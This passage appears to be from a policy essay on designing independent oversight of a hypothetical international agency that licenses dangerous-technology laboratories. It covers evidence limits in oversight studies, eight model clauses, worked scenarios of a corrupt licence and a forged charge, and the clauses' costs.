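Oversight charters aren't assigned at random, which weakens all the studies. According to News21's *Civilian oversight of police is popular, but does it work?*, 25 major American cities launched a civilian oversight agency in 2020 and 2021, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, more than in the previous five years combined. A city that acts after a scandal probably already had worse policing than its neighbours, which makes its new board look harmful. But a city whose leaders already listen to critics may be quicker to set up a strong board, so the board gets credit for improvements that came from the leaders'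 attitude.

Something similar may explain the correlation of 0.03. Gilardi and Maggetti report that countries where few parties or institutions can block the government tend to give regulators more legal independence. Hanretty and Koop found that regulators in those countries have less independence in practice. Governments may be using strong statutes to make up for weak political protection, and a simple comparison would then make the statutes look useless.

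Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for a city's tolerance of criticism or a minister's character. Lall looked for evidence that good performance leads to accountability, rather than the reverse, and found none. His method assumes that performance does not affect certain factors. A stronger test would follow the same body before and after it gains or loses a power, alongside similar bodies that did not change.

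A drafter can reasonably expect a modest benefit from good wording, and more in a country whose courts and politicians respect the law.

### Eight model clauses

Suppose 60 countries set up an agency to license laboratories that work with a dangerous technology. An Assembly of all 60 elects a Board of 15 and appoints a Director-General. The tribunal in the clauses should be an existing court that handles other organisations' disputes, so that the agency's members do not choose the judges.

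> 1. The Oversight Council has nine members. The Assembly elects three, the national science academies choose three, and a public lottery among volunteers selects three. Each serves one seven-year term. No member may work for a government, the agency or a company the agency licenses.

No appointer controls more than a third of the seats, and members can't serve a second term. The choice can also be split by having one body propose members and another approve them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests that the UN Secretary-General propose a list of experts for a council of 40 states to approve. It would also exclude people with current ties to government or industry. This method gives the whole panel more political backing, but either side can leave seats empty by refusing to agree, and the renewable two-year terms give experts a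 reason to please both.

> 2. Council members and their staff have direct access to the agency's records from the moment the agency creates them. Only the tribunal may close a file to them, for no more than thirty days at a time.

Oakland's commissioners waited two years for audit records because they depended on the police to send them. Under this clause, no official has to send the records, so a reluctant one can't delay access. Anyone who wants to keep a file closed must also make a new argument to the judges every month.

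> 3. Any four Council members may suspend a decision that permits or expands dangerous work. The decision lapses after thirty days unless at least eight Board members confirm it in a recorded vote and publish their reasons. The Council may suspend a decision only once.

Work stops if the Board does nothing, and this was the strongest feature of the successful checks in the table. The threshold of four prevents any single appointer's members from using the power alone. The Board keeps the final decision, but its members have to put their names to it. Morse and colleagues have a similar aim in letting any state add a dissenting footnote to the experts' report but requiring two-thirds of the council to change the text. The clause does not cover decisions to stop work, so an emergency halt takes effect at once.

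> 4. The Assembly may remove the Director-General or a Council member only for serious misconduct, persistent neglect of duty or lasting incapacity. Disagreement over policy is not a ground. Five Council members, eight Board members or twenty states may bring a charge. The tribunal appoints three investigators, who must report within sixty days. The Assembly may vote only if the investigators find the charge proved, and must then vote within twenty-one days. Removal requires the votes of two-thirds of the states taking part, and states that abstain count as taking part. Nobody may repeat a charge without new evidence.

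Neither side can avoid the inquiry the way the United States did in Bustani's case. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer use this clause to protect most regulators from the president, but a treaty or a company's bylaws could still contain it.

> 5. Within seven days of a charge, the tribunal may suspend the accused on full pay if the evidence is credible and the accused could interfere with the inquiry. The suspension ends when the case ends or after ninety days, whichever comes first. During the suspension, the deputy may not approve anything the accused has refused.

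Suspending Sam Altman might have let OpenAI's directors investigate him openly. The last sentence is there because someone might accuse an official just to have a friendlier deputy take over for two months.

> 6. The Council receives 2 per cent of the agency's income before the agency spends anything else. It keeps a reserve equal to one year's costs.

A fixed share prevents officials from underfunding the Council while the agency is well funded. The reserve is for years when a large member stops paying its dues.

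> 7. A member whose term has ended stays until a successor arrives. If a seat falls vacant in any other way and remains empty for sixty days, the other members fill it until the appointing body does. Any one member may read records and publish findings.

An appointer gains nothing by refusing to act, because the Council fills the seat itself. The final sentence would have let the last member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) start new investigations.

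> 8. The Assembly may amend these clauses only by a two-thirds vote and with the consent of six Council members.

Political support for a check often fades once the check starts to annoy people. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) describes how European politicians set up independent regulators, clashed with them over sensitive subjects such as energy, and sometimes took back the independence they had granted.

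### A corrupt licence

Suppose the Director-General licenses a laboratory whose owner has offered her a well-paid job. She also orders staff to withdraw a report of a leak there. An inspector notices and complains.

| Day | What happens | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Council's staff open the licence file and find the withdrawn report | None |
| 2 | The Council suspends the licence | 4 members, with 4 needed |
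| 5 | The Council charges the Director-General with serious misconduct | 6 members, with 5 needed |
| 9 | The tribunal suspends her, and her deputy takes over | None |
| 30 | The Board fails to confirm the licence | 6 for, 5 against and 4 abstaining, with 8 needed |
| 32 | The licence lapses | None |
| 61 | Investigators find that she hid the leak, but cannot prove the job offer | None |
| 79 | The Assembly removes her | 38 for, 9 against and 7 abstaining, with 36 needed |

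The laboratory has to stop on the second day, eleven weeks before the Assembly decides about the person who licensed it. The Council can act that fast because it only has to show that the licence deserves another look, while the investigators have to prove what she did and are given eight weeks to do it.

If 19 of the 54 states taking part had voted against removal or abstained, she would have returned to her job despite a published finding of misconduct against her. The clauses also depended on an inspector who was willing to complain. If the official had arranged everything by telephone and no honest report had ever reached the files, the Council might have found nothing even with its access to records.

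### A forged bank statement

Suppose a different Director-General refuses a licence to a laboratory in a powerful member state. That state finds 19 allies, and on day 0 the 20 governments accuse him of taking a bribe from a rival laboratory. They attach a forged bank statement.

The forgery is convincing, and on day 5 the tribunal suspends the Director-General. His deputy would like to grant the licence but can't, because the Director-General has already refused it. On day 38 the investigators obtain the bank's records, which show that the account never existed. They report that the charge is not proved, and he returns to office the same day without the Assembly ever voting.

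Under the rules the OPCW used in 2002, the same twenty states could have called for a vote without proving anything. If ten states had opposed them and the other thirty had abstained, the twenty would have had exactly two-thirds of the votes cast, and he would have lost his job.

He still loses 33 days and probably some of his reputation. The accusers can also forge another document and call it new evidence. A penalty for false charges might stop them, but it would also frighten honest inspectors who are not sure of their facts. It would be safer for the investigators to publish where the forgery came from and let the other states judge for themselves.

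If the investigators had been fooled, the accusers would still have needed the support of two-thirds of the states taking part. That requirement offers only a little protection, because few governments would want to defend a man whom an independent inquiry had found corrupt.

### What the clauses cost

The delay in clause 3 could do harm when an approval is urgent, for example if a laboratory needs a licence to study a new disease during an outbreak. The Board can end the delay on the first day if eight members sign their names. Removal takes up to three months, during which a deputy with less authority runs the agency. None of the clauses is fast enough for an accident that unfolds in hours, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026, so the people on duty need their own power to stop the work.

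Secrets are harder to protect. Nine members and their staff could open files on a technology that the agency exists to contain, and three of the members would be volunteers chosen by lot. A foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of them. Security vetting would reduce this risk, but it would also give the vetting service a say in who joins the Council. The agency could keep technical designs in a separate system that fewer people can open, but officials would then be tempted to put embarrassing papers there too.

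Four Council members could suspend every approval and force the Board to vote on each one. The Congressional Research Service warns in its analysis of *Slaughter* that rules on quorums and larger majorities may significantly reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all. Clause 3 limits the delay by allowing only one suspension per decision, but a Board that met monthly would soon fall behind.

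Four members could also block any amendment, including one to cut a budget share that had grown far too large. Drafters could let the Assembly amend the clauses without consent if it passed the same text twice, seven years apart. By then, nearly every member who had refused would have left. But seven years is a long time to live with a bad rule about AI, and a shorter gap would make it easier for a hostile majority to wait out the delay.
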